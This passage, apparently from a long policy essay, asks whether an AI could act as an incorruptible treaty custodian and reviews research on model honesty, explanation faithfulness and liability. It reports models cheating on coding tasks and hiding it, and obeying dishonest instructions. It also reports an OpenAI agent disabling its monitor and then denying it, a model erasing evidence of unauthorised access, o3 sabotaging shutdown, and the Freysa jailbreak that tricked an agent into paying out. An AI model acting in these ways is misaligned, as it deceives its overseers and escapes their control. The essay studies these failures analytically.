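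The three models that cheated clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27 per cent of the trials in which they cheated, which suggests that parties could not count on such a model to report its own lapses. Cheating at a coding task is very different from favouring one side in a dispute, so the percentages do not carry over to treaties. But the models differ so widely that the parties would have to ask whether the particular model they meant to appoint gives way under pressure, rather than whether AI in general does.

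Some models respond to the prospect of punishment even though they have nothing to lose. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had six models play a game in which everyone gains if all the players contribute to a common pot, but each player does better by holding back. Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time when left to itself and every time once a manager could punish it, although the punishment existed only within the game. A model that obeys a legitimate manager because of the threat of punishment might also obey someone who had seized the manager's position.

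### Persuasion

The parties are entitled to argue their case, so a custodian can't protect itself from persuasion by refusing to listen. It has to respond to good arguments and ignore manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, separates the two in roughly the right way. It counts flattery, false urgency, claims that everyone else is doing the same, and getting the other side to agree to something small before presenting the real request as a similar step as persuasion tactics, but excludes plain factual argument and accurate citation of rules and evidence.

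Ordinary AI assistants are poorly prepared for this part of the job. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have overwhelmingly built and tested agents on the assumption that the agent should help whoever it is talking to. An agent that negotiates for somebody must also deal with a counterparty who may flatter it, pressure it or invent a deadline. A treaty custodian deals with two such counterparties and should favour neither.

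The best evidence in the AI's favour comes from experiments on judging. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 United States federal judges and 91 law students. The participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case. In some versions, the defendant regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation after the war, while in others he showed no remorse and mocked the court. The defendant's likeability was legally irrelevant, but the researchers also varied a relevant factor, whether an earlier decision supported his conviction.

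GPT-4o, a model from 2024, decided the case 100 times. Precedent significantly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant had no detectable effect. The students behaved much the same way, whereas sympathy swayed the judges and precedent had no measurable effect on them. When a sympathetic defendant faced a precedent supporting his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time.

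*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested newer models on a more routine case. A woman had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-economic harm in a car crash while her friend was driving. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Half of the versions used a firm rule, which pointed to the state where the crash happened, and half used a looser standard, which pointed to the state where both friends lived. In the original experiment, 52 per cent of the 61 federal judges reached the answer that its designers considered correct. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, and so did Gemini 3 Pro.

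The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party this time, but they seemed to dislike the cap. Only 31 per cent applied it, when 46 per cent should have under the law. Posner and Saran hesitate to call this error. They think the looser standard leaves room for judgment, so the true gap between judges and models may be smaller than the headline figures. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

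Posner does not conclude that AI should replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students apply the law just as rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Rigidity is less of a fault in a treaty's custodian, since the parties appoint one because they expect to be tempted to make exceptions later. But it helps a cheat who can predict exactly how the custodian will apply a rule and arrange his affairs around it.

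Nobody in either experiment was trying hard to corrupt the model; the sympathetic details were part of the file. A public contest in November 2024 came closer to a real attack. An AI agent called Freysa controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund and had instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever talked it into handing over the money could keep it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78 per cent more, and most of the fees went into the fund. The first 481 messages failed, but the next one persuaded Freysa to release the money. The contest had lasted about a week, based on the dates in Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* (2024).

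The winner got Freysa to pay out by misleading it about what its own payment command did, not by persuading it that its rule was wrong. Freysa was apparently still trying to follow the rule when it paid. A custodian's disposition to keep a commitment is of little use if someone can confuse the custodian about what keeping it involves.

Freysa ran on a model from 2024, and current models are probably much harder to fool with the same trick. But the contest also shows that attackers can keep trying against any AI. By The Block's formula, the 482nd message cost a little over $400, and the sender stood to gain more than a hundred times as much. A judge who receives an improper approach can report it, making a second attempt riskier. Anyone who can run a private copy of the AI custodian can make thousands of attempts without alerting anybody, then use the one that works.

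### False evidence

An honest custodian, human or AI, will still give a wrong ruling if it believes a false meter reading. A human inspector who walks around a data centre may notice a locked room or a nervous technician, which an AI that receives only the figures cannot do. But the AI can compare thousands of readings with electricity use and chip shipments to catch inconsistencies that an inspector would miss. Which is easier to deceive will depend mostly on how many independent sources of evidence the parties allow the AI.

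An AI is also more vulnerable than any inspector to tampering with what it learns from, because it trains on an enormous amount of public text, some of which an interested party can alter beforehand. A speaker on a Harvard Law School panel described research from Google suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's answers by spending as little as $60 to tamper with online sources.

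That method is better suited to changing how the treaty is interpreted than to falsifying a single meter reading on a given day. Over several years, a state could fill the internet with commentary claiming that four linked training runs have always counted as four, not one. A model trained on that commentary might treat the state's preferred reading as the settled view, without anyone having offered it anything like a bribe. Governments already try to influence human judges through friendly scholarship, but a judge usually knows who wrote the articles she reads.

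### Orders from a superior

A treaty-following agent is useful only if it refuses its own government's forbidden orders. The models that researchers have studied most closely did considerably worse at this than people.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegating tasks in which people can earn more by cheating. In the main task, participants rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to do the reporting for them. The same instructions went to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to language models.

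When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, according to the summary in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, which involved under-reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The pattern was similar for three other models. It also held when the human agents received instructions that people had written for machines, and vice versa, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

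Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to moral cost, the m in the bribery inequality. Many of the human agents gave up a bonus rather than lie for a stranger, but the models showed no comparable reluctance. If moral cost were the only safeguard against a corrupt order, an AI custodian built on these models would have very little protection.

To discourage cheating, the researchers then gave the models a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting it. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. All the messages reduced cheating. The flat ban at the end of the request worked best, but even that did not usually eliminate cheating. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to restrain.

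A treaty could include flat bans of this kind, at least for the breaches its drafters foresaw. But an official who wants the AI to break the treaty is likely to control the request, and is very unlikely to put the ban at the end of it. The parties would need to attach the ban in a way that he could not undo.

People themselves also became less honest when a machine did the reporting for them. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. The figure fell to about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for the machine, and to around half when they chose examples for it to learn from. When they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15 per cent were honest. Vague instructions let people get the result they wanted without explicitly asking for it. A minister who would never order an AI to conceal a training run might tell it to protect the national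 interest and leave the details to the machine.

The four models in the delegation study are now old. Two Claude models never cheated on the impossible coding tasks, which suggests that developers can train models to be much more honest. But cheating on those tasks was a shortcut that models took on their own initiative, and resisting a shortcut is easier than disobeying the person in charge. Until somebody repeats the delegation study on current models, a state has little reason to trust that its rival's AI would refuse a dishonest order more often than its rival's civil servants would.

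### One flaw in every copy

The argument that an AI is incorruptible relies heavily on copies that can check and outvote one another. This works if the copies make mistakes for different reasons. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some models from 2024 gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question in up to half of the cases. Voting is a good remedy for this kind of inconsistency.

Voting among copies does not correct a mistake that every copy makes. When Posner and Saran gave the car crash case to GPT-4.1, it got every version with the looser standard right and every version with the firm rule wrong. It seems to have applied the law of the state where the two friends lived, regardless of the rule. In the firm-rule versions, a thousand copies of GPT-4.1 would have voted unanimously for the wrong answer. *AGI and Lock-in* states that votes remove only random drift, and its error-correction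 calculations assume independent faults. Parties could have different models vote instead, provided those models did not share the same flaws.

Copies may also be poor at removing one another from power. When Seyedin and colleagues filled their game with agents from a single model family and let them elect a manager, the first winner stayed in office indefinitely.

A human court makes the attacker's work harder. Suppose that fifteen judges each have the $400,000 threshold from the earlier example. A briber needs eight of them, which costs at least $3.2 million. If each bribe carries a separate one-in-five risk of exposure, the chance that none of the eight is exposed is about 17 per cent. An attacker facing fifteen copies of the same model needs to find only one message that works, because the same message will win over a majority. Real judges are less independent than this calculation assumes.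 They often went to the same universities, and the federal judges in the car crash experiment seem to have shared a dislike of damage caps.

Defenders of AI custodians can reasonably reply that a developer who finds out how an attacker fooled a model can correct every copy at once, whereas convicting one corrupt judge does not make her colleagues honest. The developer can also add the attack to the tests that all later versions must pass. The parties can then run old cases through the corrected model to look for other rulings that the same flaw affected, far faster than a court could rehear them.

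How useful this is depends on when someone discovers the flaw. In a system that settles thousands of small disputes, somebody will probably notice a strange ruling early, and the repair will protect everyone who comes afterwards. The retrained model will need testing again, and whoever can correct every copy can also tamper with every copy, but the parties might reasonably accept both drawbacks. Repair would help much less with a cap on AI training, which might produce only one serious dispute in a decade. A state that had discovered a flaw would have every reason to save it for that dispute, and the $10 billion would be lost before anyone repaired the model.

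## Can an AI custodian give its real reasons?

A state that loses its deposit because of a hidden flaw will not know that the flaw exists. It will have only the ruling and the AI's stated reasons, and a language model can produce reasons at any length and in good legal prose. How useful those reasons are depends on what the state wants to find out.

A party that asks an AI custodian to explain a ruling may want to know what caused it, meaning which readings, documents or phrases in the file led the AI to find a breach. It may want to know whether the treaty justifies the ruling, which depends only on the text and the facts, not on how the AI reached its decision. Or it may want to know whether the AI will change the ruling once someone shows that the ruling is wrong.

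An AI can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose it rules that four linked training runs count as one, and cites a clause that supports this reading. The ruling may be justified even if the AI would have read the clause differently had the other state been accused. But the explanation would then be unfaithful, because it leaves out a factor that helped produce the decision. An AI might also describe accurately how it misread a meter, then misread the next one in the same way.

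### Who has a right to an explanation?

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the claim that any power over other people needs to be justified, even when it produces good results. Such power exposes people to wrongful interference, ranks some above others, and takes decisions away from the community. Besides governing well, a ruler must therefore follow proper procedures, such as applying known rules, treating like cases alike and letting people contest her decisions, and she must have authority from the people she governs. She must also be able to explain how she decides, because otherwise those people cannot enforce the procedures or know what they have authorised.

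Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, she cannot show that she has any right to do so, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. A custodian that nobody could question would be in much the same position, even if its rulings were good.

Lazar holds that the powerful owe this explanation mainly to the political community that authorises them, not only to the person a decision hurts. They must be able to explain their decisions on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they need not explain every decision to everyone.

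In the running example, the two states authorise the AI, so those who run it owe an explanation to both, including the state that wins. The citizens of both countries also have a claim to one, since their governments act in their name and with their money. The laboratories that will have to plan around the ruling arguably do as well. Lazar's argument is about democratic communities, so it is less clear what it implies for a government that does not answer to its citizens.

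One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, just as a patient would rather have a drug that works better than one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that patients can rely on clinical trials, have reason to trust their doctors, and want the same outcome as their doctors do. The two states mostly lack these grounds for trust. Testers can measure how accurately an AI reads meters, but no trial can establish the right answer to a disputed question of interpretation, and each state will suspect that the other influenced the model's development.

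Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask an organisation that uses an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the system is listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. Safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

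It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, to 2 December 2027. The remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the article that defines high-risk systems is among the postponed rules, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

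Article 86 protects people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, so it would not help a state that had lost its deposit. It also requires an organisation to explain how it used a system, which is much easier than explaining what happened inside the model.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A forum reviewing a ruling would naturally start with this text. To test whether it is faithful, researchers add something to a question that sways the answer, then check whether the model mentions it.

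Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models followed these cues without mentioning them (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so the parties should not trust a ruling more because it looks thorough.

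Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to the wrong answer in the hint, and another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Among the 10,276 influenced answers, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it did not reliably increase with model size.

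How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 54 per cent of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 36 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a custodian, whose case files will be full of expert opinions and references to earlier rulings.

For many models, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. A rough keyword count found mentions of it in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The parties should therefore require the operator to keep the full chain of thought and give it to the forum with the ruling.

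The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young put DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria. A second scoring method raised the average for all 12 models from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

The written steps may also have little to do with the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 models, including GPT-5.4, depended on each written step. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks. Some of the tasks were easy, such as judging whether a review was favourable, and a strong model may not need written steps for them. The steps would probably matter more in a long treaty dispute.

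Models sometimes give plainly false accounts of their own conduct. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Do explanations help outsiders predict the next ruling?

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test, because better models fall for them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, which is another AI model, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that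 the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. A model's own explanations worked slightly better than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. A laboratory trying to predict how the AI will apply the cap next year would therefore learn something from its reasons.

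But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that one should not take active measures. When the researchers reversed the sexes, it swerved. Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, removing 6 per cent of the errors, compared with 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

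Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had less encouraging results with messier material. They searched models' responses to real users for odd behaviour, then asked the models to explain it. The explanations did not help observers predict how changes to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference may come from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no decisions about short lists of facts. A dispute over a meter reading looks like one of those decisions. An argument over whether four training runs are really one is probably closer to the messy cases, and a losing state would most want to know the AI's reasons in such arguments.

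### Reading reasons from inside the model

If the written reasons are unreliable, the forum could try to examine the model's activations instead. These are the long lists of numbers from which the model computes its next word. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of additional models that puts activations into words. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

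*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used this tool to audit its own models. In some cases the tool's output indicated that Claude Opus 4.8 was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain unauthorised access to a system and then removed the evidence, and the tool's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A forum would want to know such things about a custodian. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning steps that mattered could be identified better from a model's activations than from the written text.

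However, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the standard training does not make these claims less frequent. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague.

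They also tested whether the tool could identify the cause of a mistake. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the tool's descriptions were supposed to show whether the square caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing improved the tool in ways that helped on most of their other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances.

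Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result with three tools that read activations, including this one. They asked AI investigators to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. An investigator with the tools did no better than one with only the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when that part of the prompt did drive the behaviour, they stated the connection only 0.6 per cent of the time.

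In a treaty dispute, such a tool might show that the accused state's name was active in the model during the ruling. That would be expected, because the name appears throughout the file, and it would not establish that the name affected the ruling. The models in these experiments were much weaker than any that parties would appoint, and tools that examine the weights as well as the activations might do better. But a treaty could not safely rely on these tools yet.

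### People misreport their motives too

Supporters of AI custodians can reply that people are also poor at identifying the reasons for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them.

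Karvonen and colleagues found nearly the same behavior in Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only four times.

Courts avoid this problem because they do not depend on judges' self-knowledge. A judge publishes reasons that anyone can compare with the law and the evidence. An appeal court can reject them, and later litigants can hold her to them. If she rules against someone out of dislike, she still has to find a rule that supports the ruling, and she will have to apply the same rule to people she likes. Lazar makes the related point that institutions can explain their decisions by showing which rules they applied, what evidence they used and who had authority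 to decide, without examining anyone's private motives. He thinks computer systems could meet the same standard.

This reply deals with much of the worry about justification. The losing state's lawyers can check the clauses and readings an AI cites as easily as those a judge cites, and if the citations are wrong, what caused the ruling doesn't matter much.

It is less help when the treaty supports two readings. A capable model can argue well for either, so readers cannot tell from the argument why the model preferred one. A clever judge can do the same, but the rule she publishes restricts her in later cases. An AI's rule restricts it only if the AI applies that rule in the next case, and GPT-5.2 abandoned its principle about active measures as soon as the victims changed. The parties could make consistency more likely by adding past rulings to the AI's instructions, but they would have to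 check that this worked. Real disputes would be too rare for that, so they could invent a hundred in which the rule hurts a different state each time and see whether the AI still applies it.

### Will the AI change a wrong ruling?

If the joint commission finds a mistake and asks the AI to reconsider, the AI may still repeat the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized model from Google, on a short piece of code that generates random numbers from two inputs named "max" and "min". The model misdescribed the range of possible results in 26 of 30 runs, apparently because of the names. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs did reduced the error rate only from about 87 to 73 per cent, while renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error. Similarly, a state might explain at length that a meter's label is misleading and still get the same wrong ruling, when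 changing the label would have solved the problem.

An AI can also give way too easily. The models in Young's experiment often switched to a wrong answer because a professor supposedly preferred it, and a government could exploit this by hiring a professor to support its position. The commission should therefore test the AI with false objections as well as true ones, to see whether it reverses itself equally often for both, which would show that it is only being agreeable.

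Even a proper correction will not carry over to the next copy of the AI unless the operator adds it to the instructions or the developer retrains the model.

### Replaying the case with the names swapped

Researchers who study judicial bias have to give different judges different versions of a case and compare the averages, which reveals little about any one judge. An AI's operator can change a single detail of a case and run both versions on fresh copies of the AI as often as the budget allows.

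Suppose that the AI has ruled against State A. The commission runs the file 1,000 times as it stands and 1,000 times with the two states' names exchanged. The AI finds a breach in 620 runs when State A is the accused and in 540 when State B is, a gap of 8 percentage points. Some gap could arise by chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are:

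√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The gap is more than three and a half times this size. If the names made no difference, a gap that large would appear in about three of every 10,000 such tests.

Only the names changed, so they must have affected the rulings. State A now has proof of unequal treatment that does not depend on the AI's statements about itself, and that a litigant before a human judge could almost never obtain.

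The result does not show why the AI is biased. The AI may have learned the bias from text hostile to State A, or somebody may have deliberately trained it to be biased. It may also have considered State A's real history of cheating, and some treaties might allow it to do so. The result also does not show which of the two rates is closer to the truth. If there was no breach, the AI treats both states badly and State A somewhat worse.

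Nobody can tell whether State A's name decided the original ruling, either. If the name only ever made a finding of breach more likely, it changed the finding in about 80 of the 620 runs, or 13 per cent.

A further problem is that the AI clears State A in 38 per cent of the replayed runs, using the same file. A state should not lose $10 billion on a single run when the result is that uncertain. The parties could adopt the majority verdict of 1,000 runs, and in this example both states would lose, because both rates are above half. But the bias would remain. In a closer case, with rates of 54 and 46 per cent, the majority would convict State A and clear State B on identical evidence. It would be safer to release a deposit only if the AI found a breach in, for example, 95 per cent of runs under either name.

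Swapping the names properly is hard because the file may also reveal which state is which through the location of a data centre, its suppliers or the language of its records. If the commission changes only the names, the AI may still recognise State A, and the test will understate the bias. But changing everything that identifies State A may produce a different case. Lazar notes the same difficulty in tests for racial discrimination, since race is so closely tied to other facts about a person's life that it is hard to change by itself.

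The commission can use the same method to test the AI's stated reasons. If the AI attributes its ruling to a data centre's electricity use, the commission can remove the electricity figures and see whether the ruling changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation with an AI investigator that proposes possible causes of a behaviour, edits the prompt to test each one, and runs each version 30 times. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. A treaty dispute would cost more because its files would be much longer, but the cost would still be trivial compared with the deposit.

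Some causes are not in the file, so nobody can edit them out. For example, a model might suspect, without saying so, that it is being tested, and so behave more fairly in the replay than in the original case. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such suspicion in their experiments. The commission also needs the exact weights, instructions and data from the original ruling, so the treaty would have to require the operator to keep them.

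### Evidence that one side cannot see

On Lazar's account, a fair procedure lets those facing an adverse decision see the evidence behind it and defend themselves. States often refuse to share that evidence. In the running example, the accused state knows what its meters recorded, but its rival does not. If the AI clears the accused, the rival has to take the explanation largely on trust.

If the AI relies on satellite images or an informer's report that a rival supplied in confidence, the accused state has to answer evidence it has never seen. A faithful explanation might expose the informer, so the operator would have to choose between giving the real reasons and protecting the source.

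The commission could reduce this problem by running the replay inside a sealed processor and publishing only the totals, such as 620 and 540. Both states would then learn whether their names had affected the outcome, without seeing each other's secrets. But the accused state still could not challenge the informer's report, because it would not know what was in it.

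## Can an AI custodian be punished or made to pay?

Suppose the commission reruns State A's case with the names swapped and proves that the AI treated the two states unequally. State A will want its $10 billion back. It will probably also want somebody punished and some assurance that this won't happen again. If a human arbitrator had taken a bribe, a criminal court could meet much of this demand by convicting her. With an AI, State A may have to pursue a different person or company for each remedy, and for some remedies there may be nobody to pursue.

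### What sanctions are for

Sanctions serve four purposes. They deter misconduct by attaching a penalty to it, compensate the victim, publicly condemn the wrongdoer, and take away the wrongdoer's ability to reoffend, as when a regulator withdraws a doctor's licence.

Whoever runs an AI can easily switch it off, though the parties may not agree to do so. Compensation requires money, but the custodian doesn't have to be guilty. Deterrence works only if the custodian can foresee the penalty and has something to lose, and condemnation works only if people think the custodian can do wrong.

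The legal scholar Lawrence Solum worked through most of these problems in 1992, when he asked whether an AI could serve as a legal trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. An AI that controls two escrow deposits does much the same work. Solum thought carelessness was fairly easy to deal with, because an insurance policy could pay the damages if an AI that owned nothing invested badly. Insurers might even charge less to cover a reliable AI than a person.

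Theft was a harder case, because insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing and nobody can jail a program. Solum answered that the system he had in mind could not steal, so there was nothing to deter, and that this was a reason to prefer it to a person. He accepted that other purposes of punishment fitted such a program badly. It makes little sense to say that it deserves to suffer, and turning it off would teach people little about a trustee's duties.

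His point about insurance is more convincing today than his point about theft. Some current models cheat when they cannot complete a task honestly, so a custodian might break its rules without any human telling it to. Insurance could still cover honest errors. If the AI wrongly released a $10 billion deposit in one dispute out of 200, the expected loss would be $50 million per dispute, which two large governments could afford as a premium. But real disputes would be too rare for the insurer to estimate the error rate from them, so it would have to rely on simulated ones. It would probably also exclude deliberate tampering, which is what the parties fear most.

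### Harm without a culprit

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame a machine's maker or user because that person could predict and control what it did. Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame the makers of machines that learn, because they cannot fully predict how the machines will behave, and that the machines cannot take the blame themselves.

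Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose its own targets. The commander did not order the attack and could not have foreseen it. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

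John Danaher (2016) added a "retribution gap". People who are wronged tend to want a culprit punished, but as robots do more harm, they will increasingly find nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher worried that they would then punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. A treaty increases this danger. If the citizens of State A hear that a machine has wrongly given $10 billion of their money to a rival, they have an obvious government to blame, whether or not it did anything.

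The usual reply is that the people who chose to deploy the machine remain responsible. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders share responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, because they decide where to send it and under what restrictions. Someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable machine takes a risk with other people's lives. The US Defense Department's law of war manual similarly places the legal duties on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself, however autonomous it is.

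This reply is persuasive for weapons, whose victims had no say in the decision to use them, but weaker for a jointly appointed custodian, which State A helped choose. State A can fairly blame a developer who hid a known defect, or an operator who neglected the meters. But if everybody took reasonable care and the AI still ruled wrongly, there may be nobody to condemn.

State A could still get its money back. Courts have long made the keepers of wild animals pay for injuries without proof of carelessness, and a treaty could make somebody liable on the same basis. The responsibility gap is therefore a much more serious obstacle to condemning someone than to compensating State A.

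### Giving the AI something to lose

Some scholars want the law to act on the AI itself. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that threatening punishment would do little to deter an AI that people may switch off or retrain regardless of how it behaves. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI with its own goals would then gain from continuing to trade with people, and would lose those gains by attacking them.

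In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) develop a more detailed scheme. They argue that holding only humans liable will not be enough, because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder committed by an employee, but never the employee. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the murder by not committing it. An AI agent may likewise be better placed than its owner to prevent harm. In their view, this does not require assuming that AIs have feelings, only that they pursue goals and change course when one route serves those goals less well.

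The penalty must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair. If all the copies of a custodian pursue the same goal, deleting the one that gave a corrupt ruling barely sets back that goal.

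Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. The government gives it a secret digital key, and anything signed with the key legally counts as the company's act. The AI manager that holds the key can issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. The company owns the money and computing power that its agents need, so a fine limits what they can achieve, which gives the manager a reason to control its subordinates. Companies whose agents pursue conflicting goals will tend to run out of money, so the surviving companies will tend to have agents with consistent goals.

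There is some evidence that models act to avoid losses. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told they would never run again. In the contribution game that Seyedin and colleagues studied, the threat of punishment made one model cooperate fully. But these tests were short and the threats were immediate, so they do not show that the prospect of a court fine two years later would change how a model decides a case.

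A more serious drawback of the A-corp for a treaty custodian is that it would make the AI easier to bribe or threaten. Unlike the AI in the bribery inequality, an AI that manages a company's assets has something to lose and can use more resources. State B could offer it computing power or threaten to cut off its electricity. If the parties gave their custodian property so that a court could seize it, they would lose much of the reason for appointing an AI.

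Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp for agents in ordinary commerce, which already need to buy, sell and hold money, so the added temptation matters less. *Treaty-Following AI* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its agents are supposed to base their decisions on whether an action is lawful, not on the penalty their state would face if it were found unlawful. An agent that obeyed only to avoid penalties would break the treaty whenever a breach was worth more than the expected penalty.

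### Legal persons with empty accounts

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea that year. A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties, so a legislature could include robots. But the three worried that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability. A manufacturer could run a risky business in a robot's name and leave the robot with very little money. Victims who won their case would then collect almost nothing.

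Courts can sometimes look behind a company and make its owners pay, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also pointed out that a sufficiently independent robot might have no human giving it instructions, so a court that looked behind it might find nobody to hold liable.

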